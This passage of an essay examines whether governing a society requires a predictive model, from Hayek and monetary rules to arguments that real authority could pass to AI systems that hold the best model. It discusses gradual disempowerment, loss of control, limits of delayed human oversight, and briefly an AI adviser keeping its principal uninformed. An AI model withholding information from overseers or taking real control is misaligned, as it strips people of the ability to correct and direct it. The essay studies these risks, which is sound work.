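Beer thought that nobody was better qualified to model a factory than the people who worked in it, although in practice trained engineers did the job. The economist Friedrich Hayek had based a case against central planning on this kind of local knowledge. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argued that running an economy would be a problem of pure logic if one mind had all the relevant facts. But the facts exist only as scattered and often contradictory pieces of knowledge held by different people. One person knows of a machine that stands idle half the week, and another earns a living by finding cargo for ships that would otherwise sail half empty.

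Hayek thought this knowledge could not reach a central planner as statistics. Compiling statistics means lumping together things that differ in location, quality and other details, and a particular decision may depend on just those details. Much of the knowledge also goes out of date quickly. Hayek therefore wanted the people on the spot to make the decisions. They would still need to know how their plans fit in with everyone else's, and he argued that they could learn enough about this from prices.

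Hayek's example is tin. Suppose a new use for tin has appeared or a source of supply has disappeared. The users of tin don't need to know which of these happened, or where. They see that tin costs more, so they use less of it, and some switch to substitutes. This makes the substitutes scarcer, and the adjustment spreads through the economy although hardly anyone knows what started it.

Some arithmetic shows why the cause doesn't matter to them. Hayek gives no formula for how prices move, so we can assume a simple one in which the price rises each week by half the current shortage in tonnes. At a price of p, users want 100 − p tonnes a week. The mines supply 60 tonnes a week, so the price is steady at 40. Then a mine closes and supply falls to 40 tonnes, and merchants cover the shortage from their stocks at first.

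| Week | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 40 | 50 | 55 | 57.5 | 58.75 |
| Shortage (tonnes) | 20 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

The price approaches 60, and the users cut their consumption from 60 tonnes to 40. Suppose instead that no mine closes, but a new industry starts buying 20 tonnes a week at any price. The shortages, the prices and the original users' cut are exactly the same as before.

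### Whether a market is a regulator

A regulator needs a goal, and nobody chooses one for a market. In Hayek's account, only individuals know how important their various ends are. But an observer can choose an outcome and ask whether the market keeps it within bounds, as Virgo and colleagues do for thermostats and doorstops. The market is a regulator, and a fairly good one, if the chosen outcome is a balance between supply and demand for tin. It may not be one if the outcome is that everyone has enough to eat, since the market for bread can balance while people with no money go hungry.

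Whether the tin market has a model depends on the kind of model. It has one in Conant and Ashby's sense, because the amount users consume is a function of the state of the tin supply. Two states, the closed mine and the new industry, lead to the same consumption, just as the hunter used one shot for two different flights. The market also has an internal model in the control theorists' sense. Its price rule is the same as the integral autopilot's, with the shortage in place of the compass error, so it can cancel any constant change in scarcity without the size of the change as an input.

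The market has no predictive model of the economy, however. Nobody can tell from a price of 60 whether the closed mine will reopen, or what would happen if the government banned tin exports. The traders make the predictions, and each needs to foresee only a small part of the economy. So a market can regulate the scarcity of a particular good without anyone modelling the whole economy, but it can't be said to steer a society towards a goal that nobody has given it.

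Prices let people act with little knowledge, but some decisions require more. A manufacturer deciding how much tin to buy this week needs only the price, whereas a government deciding whether to build a smelter needs to know why the price has risen and how long the cause will last. This illustrates Wentworth's theorem about memory, in which a regulator that faces more kinds of decision has to keep more information.

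Hayek concedes to the planners that a group of experts may command the best scientific knowledge, that prices work less well when they are rigid, and that a single mind with all the information could conceivably find the same solution as the market. He objects that no such mind exists and that the knowledge can't be delivered to one in time. This is a powerful objection to a planning office that relies on yearly statistics. But it depends partly on what people can record and transmit, so it could weaken as technology improves, for instance if AI systems came to hold models that contain this knowledge.

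### Institutions as simplified representations

Another account places the model in institutions rather than in a central office or individual heads. It starts from the work of Herbert Simon, a political scientist and AI pioneer, who argued that people lack the capacity to find the best solution to most problems and settle for one that is good enough. They also build institutions that reduce the complexity they face. Social scientists who follow Simon describe markets, bureaucracies and democracies as ways of producing simplified representations of society. A market reduces the circumstances of production to a price, a bureaucracy sorts people and things into categories, and a democracy condenses public opinion into votes and surveys.

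Even monkeys can share a model that none of them had to design. Macaques exchange signals of submission, from which the troop forms a ranking, a rough consensus about who would win a fight. Each animal can then predict how a confrontation would go without remembering every earlier encounter.

A simplified representation always leaves something out, and the omission can benefit some people at others' expense. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers could trade it without inspecting each load. Grain elevator owners, who bought from the farmers, learned to mix just enough good grain into a poorer batch to raise the whole batch to a higher grade. The farmers felt cheated but found it hard to organize against a system that looked purely technical.

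The representation can also be false. In Maoist China, provincial statistics greatly exaggerated the harvests, and the central authorities took crops based on those figures. More than 30 million people starved. The government had a model of its agriculture and acted on it, but a regulator that acts on a systematically wrong model can do worse than one that has none, as with the player who copies the computer's string in reverse.

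This account describes large institutions more accurately than a choice between one central model and no model. But it also makes the claim that steering requires a model much easier to satisfy, because if every price, form and ballot counts as part of a model, any society that survives has one. The claim then risks becoming as trivial as it was for the doorstop. Nobody can predict anything from a price or a census category without also having a belief about how people will behave. The model used for steering belongs to whoever makes that prediction and has the power to act on it.

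### Muddling through

In 1959 the political scientist Charles Lindblom defended a way of governing that needs much less prediction. His article *The Science of "Muddling Through"* begins with an official making policy on inflation. In theory, the official should list every value at stake, from full employment to the protection of small savings, predict how every possible policy would affect each of them, and choose the best policy. Lindblom thought this impossible for any complicated problem. In practice, the official aims mainly to keep prices level, compares a few policies that differ only slightly from the present one, picks one, and expects to repeat the process.

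Lindblom argued that this is a sound method. Past steps help the official predict what similar steps will do, so the official doesn't need a theory that covers large changes. Each step also tests the predictions behind the previous one, and a small mistake is usually quick to correct. People who disagree about values can often still agree on a particular policy. If one agency overlooks a harm, another agency or interest group that cares about it will probably object. In a later book Lindblom suggested that this mutual adjustment accounts for far more of a government's coordination than orders from the top do.

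This is error-controlled regulation, which works if errors show up soon, are small and can be undone by the government. A country can't test a war on a small scale before deciding whether to fight it. Delays are a more common problem. Skogestad's feedback loop became unstable when its response came too late, and a change in interest rates can take a year or more to have its full effect on inflation. Lindblom's official also has to make predictions, since comparing even two similar policies means guessing what each would do. The method replaces a complete model of society with a small one that covers only policies similar to the present one.

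### The Taylor rule

Monetary policy is the best place to test this position, because economists have reduced it to formulas that contain no forecast. The most famous is the one that the economist John Taylor published in 1993. It sets the central bank's interest rate, in per cent, as

interest rate = 2 + inflation + ½(inflation − 2) + ½(output gap).

The output gap is the percentage by which the economy's output exceeds its sustainable level. The 2 in the brackets is the inflation target, and the first 2 is Taylor's figure for the neutral real rate, the interest rate after inflation that neither speeds up nor slows the economy. If inflation is 4 per cent and output is 1 per cent above its sustainable level, the rule gives 2 + 4 + 1 + ½ = 7.5 per cent. If inflation is on target and the gap is zero, it gives 4 per cent. When inflation rises by one point, the rule raises the interest rate by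 one and a half points, so borrowing becomes more expensive even after allowing for inflation, which discourages spending.

The rule needs only two readings and some arithmetic, but it is not entirely free of models, because it assumes that the neutral real interest rate is 2 per cent. Suppose the neutral rate is 1 per cent instead. In the long run the output gap closes, and the interest rate minus inflation must equal 1. According to the rule, it also equals 2 + ½(inflation − 2). Both can be true only if inflation is 0, so inflation settles two points below the target, just as the proportional autopilot settles at the wrong value in a crosswind.

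A first-difference rule avoids this error by using the same two readings to set the *change* in the interest rate rather than its level. When the output gap is closed, the bank keeps cutting as long as inflation is below the 2 per cent target, whatever the neutral rate may be. This is integral control, with the current interest rate as the stored correction. But the bank still has to estimate what level of output the economy can sustain. If it believes the gap is one point when it is really zero, and gives both readings the same weight, inflation settles one point too low.

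### One rule in four rival models

Economists disagree about how the economy works, so a rule that is best according to one model may be harmful if another model is right. In *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty*, Levin, Wieland and Williams (1998) tested rules in four models of the American economy, including one used by Federal Reserve staff. The models differed in many respects, such as how prices and spending change over time.

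For each model and each type of rule, they calculated a frontier, which shows how steady inflation can be at each level of output stability. They excluded rules that made the interest rate swing too much. In all four models, first-difference rules did much better than Taylor-type rules. More complicated rules, which responded to more variables or to older data, did hardly any better than the first-difference rules.

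They then asked what would happen if the central bank had picked the wrong model. A first-difference rule from one model's frontier also came very close to the frontier in each of the other three. The complicated rules could be tuned closely to one model but typically did badly in the others. Skogestad's feedforward controller failed in the same way once the process no longer matched its figures.

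This is good evidence that a regulator can rely too heavily on a detailed model, but weaker evidence that a central bank can do without models altogether. Levin and colleagues needed four models to find out which rules were robust, and all their tests were simulations. The models also shared some assumptions, including that prices adjust slowly and that monetary policy has no lasting effect on output, so a rule that does well in all four could still fail if one of these is false. Taylor and Williams (2010) recount in *Simple and Robust Rules for Monetary Policy* that simple rules first came out of research on models of this kind in the 1970s and 1980s. Economists therefore needed predictive models to recommend these rules, even though an official may not need one to follow them.

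### When people respond to the policy

Governing a society differs from heating a room with a thermostat because people change their behaviour when they expect the government to change its policy. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that this undermines the usual way of building models for policy, an argument now called the Lucas critique. An equation fitted to the past describes how people behaved under past policies. If a government uses it to choose a new policy, people may respond in a way that makes the equation false.

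Suppose that unemployment depends on whether inflation surprises people, according to the equation

unemployment = 5 − ½(inflation − expected inflation).

When inflation is higher than people expected, firms take on more workers for a while. Suppose a central bank has aimed at 2 per cent inflation for twenty years and missed it by random amounts, so everyone expects 2 per cent. An economist who studies the records will find that unemployment = 6 − ½(inflation) fits the data perfectly. This seems to imply that raising inflation from 2 per cent to 4 would reduce unemployment from 5 per cent to 4.

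The government tries this, and at first it works. Then people come to expect 4 per cent inflation, and unemployment returns to its original 5 per cent, with inflation twice as high as before. The economist's statistics were correct, but the equation predicted unemployment reliably only as long as nobody used it to steer the economy.

The example violates the 1970 theorem's assumption that p(S), the probabilities of the system's states, is the same under every policy. Here the state includes the inflation people expect, which is 2 per cent under the old policy and 4 per cent under the new one. The best policy for the old p(S) is therefore not the best policy once the government adopts it. Wentworth's and Harwood's repairs don't help, because they also assume that the regulator cannot change these probabilities. The internal model principle has a similar difficulty, because in its general version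 the environment changes by its own rule, unaffected by the controller.

The world-model theorem of Richens and colleagues allows actions to change the state, but it assumes stationarity, meaning that the probability of each result depends only on the present state and action, and that this relationship stays the same over time. Adding people's expectations to the state can sometimes make this assumption hold. For example, if people always expect last year's inflation to continue, adding last year's inflation is enough. This approach fails if people try to work out the central bank's future policy. A half-point rise in interest rates that everyone thinks is a one-off will have less effect than the same rise when everyone expects nine more. The state of the economy and the action are the same in both cases, but the result also depends on what policy people think the bank is following.

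Lucas's argument counts against models that only summarize past correlations, so in a way it strengthens the case for deeper models. A government that plans to change its policy needs to know how people form their expectations, not just how they behaved when their expectations were different. Richens and Everitt reached a similar conclusion about agents that must cope with changed surroundings, although their theorem doesn't cover decisions that change the surroundings.

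Economists responded by building models in which people anticipate policy. All four of the models that Levin and colleagues used assume rational expectations, meaning that people make the best possible forecasts given what they know, including the central bank's rule. Real people are unlikely to forecast so well, and a rule that looks robust under this assumption may be less robust without it. But the assumption gives a further reason to prefer simple rules, because the public can learn them more easily, and expectations can settle once it has. In these models, the central bank may follow a formula that involves no forecasts, while the households and firms it is trying to steer have an accurate model of the bank.

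## The argument that control passes to AI systems when they hold the model

Even if a central bank follows a simple formula, somebody has to choose the formula and notice when it no longer suits the economy. Suppose AI systems come to do that work better than economists. The bank's governors could still set interest rates with full legal authority, but rely on the systems for every judgement about what a change in rates would do. The AI systems would then hold the model that the bank uses to make its decisions.

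The argument that control would pass to them as well has four premises:

1. Steering a society towards many different and distant goals requires a model that predicts how the society will respond.
2. AI systems come to hold a better model of this kind than any human institution does.
3. Institutions stop maintaining their own models.
4. People without a model of their own cannot tell which recommendations to reject, so they approve nearly all of them.

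If all four are true, people keep the title to decide but lose the ability, and the AI systems gain control.

### What the theorems contribute

The best support for the claim that steering requires a predictive model is a theorem by Richens and colleagues about agents that are competent at many goals that take many steps. The theorem applies to a society only by analogy, because a society does not meet its assumptions. People change their behaviour when policy changes, and a government cannot return a society to its state before a war.

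The theorem also applies only to agents that are already competent. Governments miss many of their long-term goals, so the theorem would not show that they have a predictive model even if its other assumptions held. It would better fit an AI system that could reliably achieve whatever long-term goal a government gave it. If the analogy holds, such a system's policy would encode a model of the society, whether or not anyone had set out to build one.

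Touchette and Lloyd's inequality needs fewer assumptions, but it concerns only information about the present state, not predictions of what actions would do.

No theorem about regulators implies that AI systems will have the better model, or that institutions will neglect their own. The theorems also do not distinguish between a person with the right to decide and an adviser who works out the decision. If the hunter in the pheasant shoot fired whichever shot a sharp-eyed companion called out, Conant and Ashby's proof would apply to the pair exactly as it did to the hunter alone, and would not show which of them was in control.

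### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's board but often little control over it, and top executives often approve their divisions' projects without much scrutiny.

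In the theory, a principal has the right to choose among several projects, and an agent advises her. The projects look alike until someone investigates them, and at least one would do her serious harm. The principal has probability E of learning what all the projects are worth, and the agent has probability e. If she is informed, she picks the project that is best for her and gains B. If only the agent is informed, he recommends the project he likes best, and she approves it because choosing blindly would be worse. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead. The agent therefore decides with probability (1 − E)e.

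Now let the principal be a government and the agent an AI system with e = 0.9. The table shows what happens if the government's own chance of being informed falls from 0.6 to 0.1.

| | E = 0.6 | E = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The government decides | 60% | 10% |
| The AI system decides | 36% | 81% |
| Neither knows enough to act | 4% | 9% |

The law is the same in both columns, and the government can still overrule any recommendation.

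How much the government loses depends on how closely its interests match the system's. The share of B that the government can expect from the project the system prefers is α. The government's expected benefit, before the cost of its own research, is EB + (1 − E)eαB, so the fall in E reduces it by (0.5 − 0.45α)B. If their interests match completely, α is 1 and the loss is 0.05B, which comes from the greater chance that neither is informed. The loss is 0.275B if α is 0.5, and 0.455B if α is 0.1.

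The theory also gives a reason why an institution might let its own model decay. An uninformed government can expect αeB from the system's advice, so becoming informed is worth an extra (1 − αe)B. That gain falls as the system becomes better informed or more trustworthy. If α is 0.9 and research costs the government ½BE², its best choice is E = 1 − 0.9e.

| | e = 0.5 | e = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of becoming informed | 0.55B | 0.19B |
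| The government's best choice of E | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| The AI system decides | 23% | 73% |
| The government's benefit after research costs | 0.60B | 0.83B |

At first, the government is better off handing over most of its decisions. But suppose a new version of the system has different aims, and α falls to 0.3. If the government could resume its own research, it would raise E to 0.73 and receive 0.54B. If it has dismissed its experts and E stays at 0.19, it receives 0.39B. Aghion and Tirole's principal knows α and can choose her effort accordingly, so this further loss does not arise in their model. The argument about AI therefore also requires that lost expertise is slow to rebuild or that the government would not notice the change in α.

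Overload and urgency also reduce what a principal knows. If the government in the last column had to spread its research over ten such systems, with the cost depending on the total, it would be informed about only 2 per cent of each system's decisions. A principal who loses money by waiting investigates less, and may not check at all if she trusts the agent enough.

Aghion and Tirole see an advantage in a principal who knows less, because an agent works harder on proposals when she is less likely to overrule him. An AI system that searched just as hard either way would not offer that advantage. They also show when an agent would want to keep the principal uninformed. He gains from helping her learn only if β, the share of his greatest possible benefit that he can expect when she chooses, is greater than e, the probability that he is informed. An adviser who is informed 90 per cent of the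 time therefore keeps quiet unless β is above 0.9. This would apply to an AI system only if it had its own preferences about the outcome.

In the theory, an uninformed principal approves everything because the agent's favourite project is assumed to be no worse for her than doing nothing. If it could be worse, and the agent can provide evidence that she can check, she can refuse every proposal until he shows that it is not harmful. How well people can steer in this way, through models they do not hold, is a separate question.

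### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over society without any AI system seizing power. They think economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but perhaps more because all three need people to run. This protection would weaken as AI systems became better and cheaper substitutes for people.

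In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of it. People can buy what they want mainly because employers pay them to work. If AI systems did the work, people would lose that income, and firms would have less reason to produce what people want. A state also needs its citizens to pay taxes, run its offices and serve in its army and police, where they can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits with an oil-rich state, which can more easily ignore its citizens because it does not need their taxes. Culture has depended on people too. Beliefs that badly harmed the communities that held them tended to disappear along with those communities, but AI systems could go on spreading such beliefs.

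Fixing a problem in one area can cause harm in another. For example, if the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would have money to spend, but they would rely on a government that no longer needed them.

This argument is mainly about bargaining power, whereas the regulator theorems concern knowledge. The citizens of an oil state may understand its economy well and still have little influence over it. Most voters in a democracy could not predict the effects of a rise in interest rates, but a government that needs their work and taxes has to take some notice of them. The theorems add a reason to expect that an AI system good enough to take over the steering would contain a model of what it steers. But even if a country kept its human forecasters, and so its own model, its citizens could still lose their bargaining power.

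The two arguments partly overlap. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals stop developing skills that they expect AI to take over. This could lead an institution to neglect its own model before AI systems had a better one. They also expect democratic procedures to survive in form. Politicians would then have formal but not real authority, because they would still pass laws but would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Anyone who reviewed the systems' work might need other AI systems to do it.

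They add a pressure missing from the economists' theory, in which the principal delegates only as far as it suits her. A company that closely supervised its AI systems might lose customers to a faster rival that did not. Its managers could then feel forced to give up control even if they thought the systems' aims differed from their own.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that these scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled after institutions had stopped training their own experts, people and AI systems might both lack a good enough model.

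People could also lose control without it passing to anything else. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. They point out that people can lose this ability through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar case, in which each AI system does what its users ask while society as a whole drifts away from what people want. People would then have lost control without the AI systems having it.

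### How well AI systems predict events

Forecasting tournaments offer the most direct comparison between AI systems and people as predictors of society. Their questions cover topics such as elections, wars and economic statistics. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap had shrunk to 0.26 points by the summer of 2026, far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the professionals still ranked above every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points.

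The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he explains that he changed his mind a year later, when a bot was leading the summer Metaculus Cup. He had by then been working with an AI forecasting company. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters by July 2026. However, the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable each year. On questions taken from prediction markets, forecasters also see the market price, and a system can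 do well by staying close to it.

AI systems already make forecasts at far lower cost than human superforecasters. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked an AI system how likely it was that people in the United States would catch half as many colds by 2040. It answered 7 per cent, citing 212 sources, in five minutes and for $8. A second AI system answered 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster said between 5 and 10 per cent. Hiring a team of superforecasters for such a question would take weeks and cost thousands of dollars.

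The researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI will never do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because so much of the remaining error is due to chance. Even if they are right, an institution could have good reason to stop doing its own forecasting if equally accurate AI forecasts were much cheaper.

### Predicting what an action would do

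Steering requires predictions about the effects of actions, which ordinary tournament questions do not test. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of whether the economy will be worse if the opposition wins the next election. A yes would not show that voting for the opposition would harm the economy, because the answer may be yes simply because a weak economy helps the opposition win.

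Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on "if" questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought the systems had improved but were still behind the best human forecasters on these questions.

Researchers can check a causal forecast about a computer game by replaying the game from a saved position, which they can't do with an election. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) used Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations build cities, develop technology and fight wars. Language models read a report on the state of a game and predicted what would happen later. In some tests the researchers changed one thing, such as a civilization's form of government, and then let the game continue.

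The researchers scored yes-or-no questions by the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, so lower scores are better and answering 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. In the tests with a change, all nine models they compared adjusted their forecasts in the right direction on average. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.360 when the researchers changed a civilization's government. It scored 0.165 when the question was worded as an "if" but nothing changed, so the conditional wording did not cause the worse score.

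The models also predicted distant events less accurately. On ordinary questions, the nine models averaged 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead and 0.287 for events 150 turns ahead, the latter worse than always answering 50 per cent. Lee and colleagues present the tests with changes as demonstrations, and the models are about a year old or older. A game with fixed rules and simple computer opponents may also be a poor guide to how well AI systems would predict a real society.

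Results from real experiments are more favourable to AI. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave language models the published plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomized trials, and asked how large the effects would be. The results came out after the models' training data ended. On 862 results from 21 papers, the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for predicting the average effect from the other papers. On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, these errors would be about 0.8 and 1.2 points. The models also gave ranges meant to contain the result 80 per cent of the time, and the ranges contained it roughly that often.

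These are predictions of the effects of actions, so they are strong evidence that AI systems can predict more than the ordinary course of events. But Vivalt compares the models with simple averages, not with economists' predictions. Trials also usually affect only a limited group, whereas a national policy can change what everyone expects, and Lucas argued that past evidence misleads when that happens.

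Some researchers instead use language models to simulate the people concerned. Vivalt recounts that Ashokkumar and colleagues used simulated responses to predict the results of experiments, mainly survey experiments in psychology and political science. Chetty and colleagues used "digital twins" of people in job training to predict how they would have fared without it. A reliable simulation of a whole population would let a government try out policies in advance, as Cybersyn's economic simulator was supposed to do. Such a simulation would have to do more than predict survey answers, since people do not always do what they say they would.

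### Whether anyone acts on the predictions

A better model does not guide a system until decisions depend on it, and much less is known about how far decisions depend on AI models than about how accurate those models are. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, shows forecasts from three AI companies beside those of experts and the public in its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales*. This makes the forecasts easy to consult but gives them no power over decisions.

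Scott Alexander predicts in Astral Codex Ten that well-run companies will hand some of their strategic thinking to AI systems, but he is pessimistic about politicians, who already adopt policies that hardly any expert supports. His own behaviour shows how difficult it can be to defer to these systems. He asked two of them about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, a cause his movement has funded heavily. They answered 1 and 2.2 per cent. He did not give up hope, arguing that the question was unlike those on which the systems had proved themselves. This is reasonable, but people could say the same about many forecasts they dislike, particularly those about distant and unusual events.

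The forecasting results also do not show whether people who rely on AI lose their own skill. The professionals on Metaculus practise constantly, so their scores are a poor guide to the skill of officials who no longer make their own forecasts.

Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority by how often a superior overrules subordinates, adjusted for proposals that subordinates never make because they expect a refusal. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. Neither figure would be enough by itself. Suppose a ministry approves 95 of an AI system's 100 recommendations. If its officials, working alone, would have chosen the same option 90 times, they mostly agree with the system because they understand the problem. If they would have chosen the same option no more often than by chance, they are approving advice they cannot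 judge, and the system has the real authority.

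## The argument that people can steer through models they do not hold

A taxi passenger can reach an unfamiliar street without knowing the way. She gives the driver the address, objects if the car seems to be going the wrong way, and can ask to see the driver's map or get a second opinion from another driver. People who think humans can stay in control of AI systems that model society better than humans do propose similar methods. Humans could set the systems' goals, correct bad results, recover the systems' models, or check one system against another.

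### Setting the goals

Chin and colleagues define control as setting achievable goals and reliably achieving them. This does not require people to control the AI systems directly, because the definition separates the entity that sets a goal from the system that achieves it. A shepherd controls a flock through a dog without commanding each sheep, and a delivery company chooses routes and pays bonuses but leaves the driving to its drivers. However, the outcome must depend on what someone does, which rules out control over events like the sunrise.

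The table lists the four conditions for control in this sense and what Chin and colleagues think humanity needs to meet each one.

| Condition | What it means | What humanity needs |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and resetting goals | Choosing achievable goals and replacing those that fail | Gradual changes of goal, through bodies such as the United Nations |
| A working control loop | Sensing, deciding and intervening, over and over | Extreme caution about using AI in decisions about war |
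| Requisite variety | Enough capacity to counteract disturbances | Less dependence on a few AI companies |
| Goal alignment | Parts of the system whose goals serve the overall goal | Checks on how recommendation algorithms change what people want |

They think the slowness of international institutions may be an advantage, because it leaves time to see whether a new goal does any good. They worry about war because earlier weapons changed only what armies could do, whereas AI can also change what armies decide to do. On variety, they distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. A powerful heater is no help in a blizzard if someone has set it never to run at full power. Similarly, officials who are allowed to reject an AI system's advice but never do have less variety than the law suggests.

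In their account of the control loop, Chin and colleagues take the good regulator theorem to show that a decision-maker needs a good model of its surroundings to work out what its interventions will do. The 1970 proof does not support the need for a predictive model of this kind. But their requirement applies to the decision-maker inside the system, and someone else can set the goals. An AI system could therefore hold the model while people remained in control.

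This division of labour works well when the goal is easy to choose. The owner of a thermostat knows what 21 °C feels like, and warming the room has few other effects. A government that tells an AI system to reduce unemployment to 3 per cent needs to know whether that is achievable and what it would do to inflation. If it relies on the system for those predictions too, it is again approving advice it cannot judge. Similarly, Chin and colleagues suggest that organizations let AI systems set low-level goals, which people can check, but only advise on strategic ones, because it is hard to tell that a strategy was wrong even after carrying it out.

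AI systems may also affect what people want. Chin and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment on about 5,000 users of the social network X. Switching on its algorithmic feed made users' political attitudes more conservative, and the change persisted after they returned to a chronological feed. Voters who set the goals of an AI system might therefore be passing on preferences they got from another AI system.

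How much decision-making people should hand to AI became a public dispute in November 2026, when Axios reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic thought humanity would, and in many cases should, give decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Meta's head of AI and the head of OpenAI said humans should stay in charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting to surrender human free will, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. That distinction is clear for a taxi, where the passenger chooses the destination and little else is at stake, but less clear for a central bank. A system given the task of keeping inflation at 2 per cent is also choosing goals if it decides how much unemployment to accept along the way.

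### Correcting bad results

Voters seldom know what a rise in interest rates will do, but they notice when prices have gone up and can vote the government out. They use feedback, which can work without a predictive model. Chin and colleagues give the example of Klarna, a payments company. In 2024 it reported that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, and it reduced its workforce. Service then got worse, especially in unusual cases, and the company started hiring people again. Its managers could see that customers were unhappy without understanding how the assistant worked.

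Feedback is much less effective when news of the results arrives late. Suppose an AI system schedules a country's hospital appointments, and let x be the number of days by which the average wait exceeds the target. Each month, officials order a reduction equal to a fraction k of the excess in the latest report, which is d months old. If each order takes full effect within a month, then

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−d).

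With up-to-date reports, d is 0 and the excess shrinks to nothing for any k between 0 and 2. With older reports, it shrinks to nothing only if

0 < k < 2 sin(π/(2(2d + 1))).

At this limit, the excess swings up and down forever without growing or shrinking. Substituting x(t) = e^(iωt), a steady swing of frequency ω, gives e^(iω) − 1 = −k e^(−iωd). The two sides have the same magnitude when k = 2 sin(ω/2). The smallest k for which their angles also match has ω = π/(2d + 1), so each full swing lasts 4d + 2 months.

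| Age of report, d | k must be below | Length of a swing at the limit | Largest k that never overshoots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 2 | 2 months | 1 |
| 1 month | 1 | 6 months | 0.25 |
| 2 months | 0.62 | 10 months | 0.15 |
| 5 months | 0.28 | 22 months | 0.07 |

Suppose the average wait jumps to 10 days above the target, the reports are two months old, and the officials try to remove the whole reported excess every month (k = 1). The excess stays at 10 for two more months, reaches 0 in month 3, and then goes to −10, −20, −20, −10, 10, 30 and 40, because the officials keep correcting a problem they have already solved. If the reports are five months old and the officials choose the largest k that avoids overshooting, the excess falls steadily but takes 25 months to get below one day.

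In 1957 the engineer Otto Smith described a way to regain the lost speed, now called a Smith predictor. Instead of correcting the excess in the last report, the officials use a model to estimate what the excess is now:

estimated excess = last reported excess + effects of all orders not yet visible in the reports.

If the model is right and nothing else has disturbed the waiting times, the estimate is exact and the officials can safely use k = 1. Because the reports are five months old, they learn of the 10-day excess in month 5, order a 10-day reduction, and have removed the excess by month 6. The reports still show an excess of 10 days in the following months, but the officials can work out from the model that their order has already removed it.

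The model doesn't have to be perfect. If orders have 50 per cent more effect than it predicts, the excess still shrinks toward zero, going from 10 to −5 to 2.5 at six-month intervals. But if orders have twice the predicted effect, the excess alternates between 10 and −10 forever.

This is encouraging for people who lack a model of the whole society, because the predictor needs only a record of their own orders and a reasonable estimate of how strong each order's effect is. Officials could keep such a model themselves, but they would have to learn it from experience, which is difficult if the public or the AI system responds differently each time. If they asked the AI system for the estimate instead, they would again depend on its model.

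How much a delay matters depends on its length compared with how fast things go wrong. A commenter on the LessWrong post *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* notes that the heat from a heating system reaches the thermostat within minutes, much faster than the weather changes, so the delay hardly matters. It may matter more for overseers of AI. The physicist Aguirre (2023) writes in *Keep the Future Human* that superintelligent systems could operate hundreds of times faster than people. If such a system took a hundred steps before its overseers learned the result of one, they could correct no more than about 1.6 per cent of the reported deviation per step.

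Some problems also feed on themselves, as when patients who have waited too long become sicker and need more appointments. If the excess would grow by a fraction g each month without intervention, the equation becomes

x(t+1) = (1 + g)·x(t) − k·x(t−d),

and no value of k works unless g is below 1/d. With reports five months old, officials cannot contain a problem that grows by 20 per cent a month or more, however hard or gently they respond to the latest report. With a delay of a hundred steps, growth of 1 per cent per step is already too fast. A predictor that included the growth could still contain it, so here speed and safety both depend on having a model.

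This method fails when harm is irreversible, because feedback acts only after an error has appeared. That hardly matters for a late train or a bad month of customer service, but voters who remove a government that started a war cannot bring back the dead. Chin and colleagues accept that people will sometimes lose control and think the important question is whether they can recover it. They advise organizations to give AI systems more responsibility in small, reversible steps, and to demote any system that does worse than what it replaced. This is sensible, but someone still has to predict which steps are reversible. Klarna could hire new staff within a year or so, while a country that stopped training doctors would need much longer to reverse its decision.

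### Recovering the model

If an AI system has the best model of a society, people might be able to extract a copy of that model. Richens and colleagues suggest using their theorem for this, since it shows how to extract a predictive model from the choices of an agent competent at many long tasks. They expect AI systems to become capable in areas that people cannot yet model, which would make the systems' behaviour hard to audit or correct. Extraction would become more accurate as the systems got better at long tasks, so it would be most useful when the risk was greatest.

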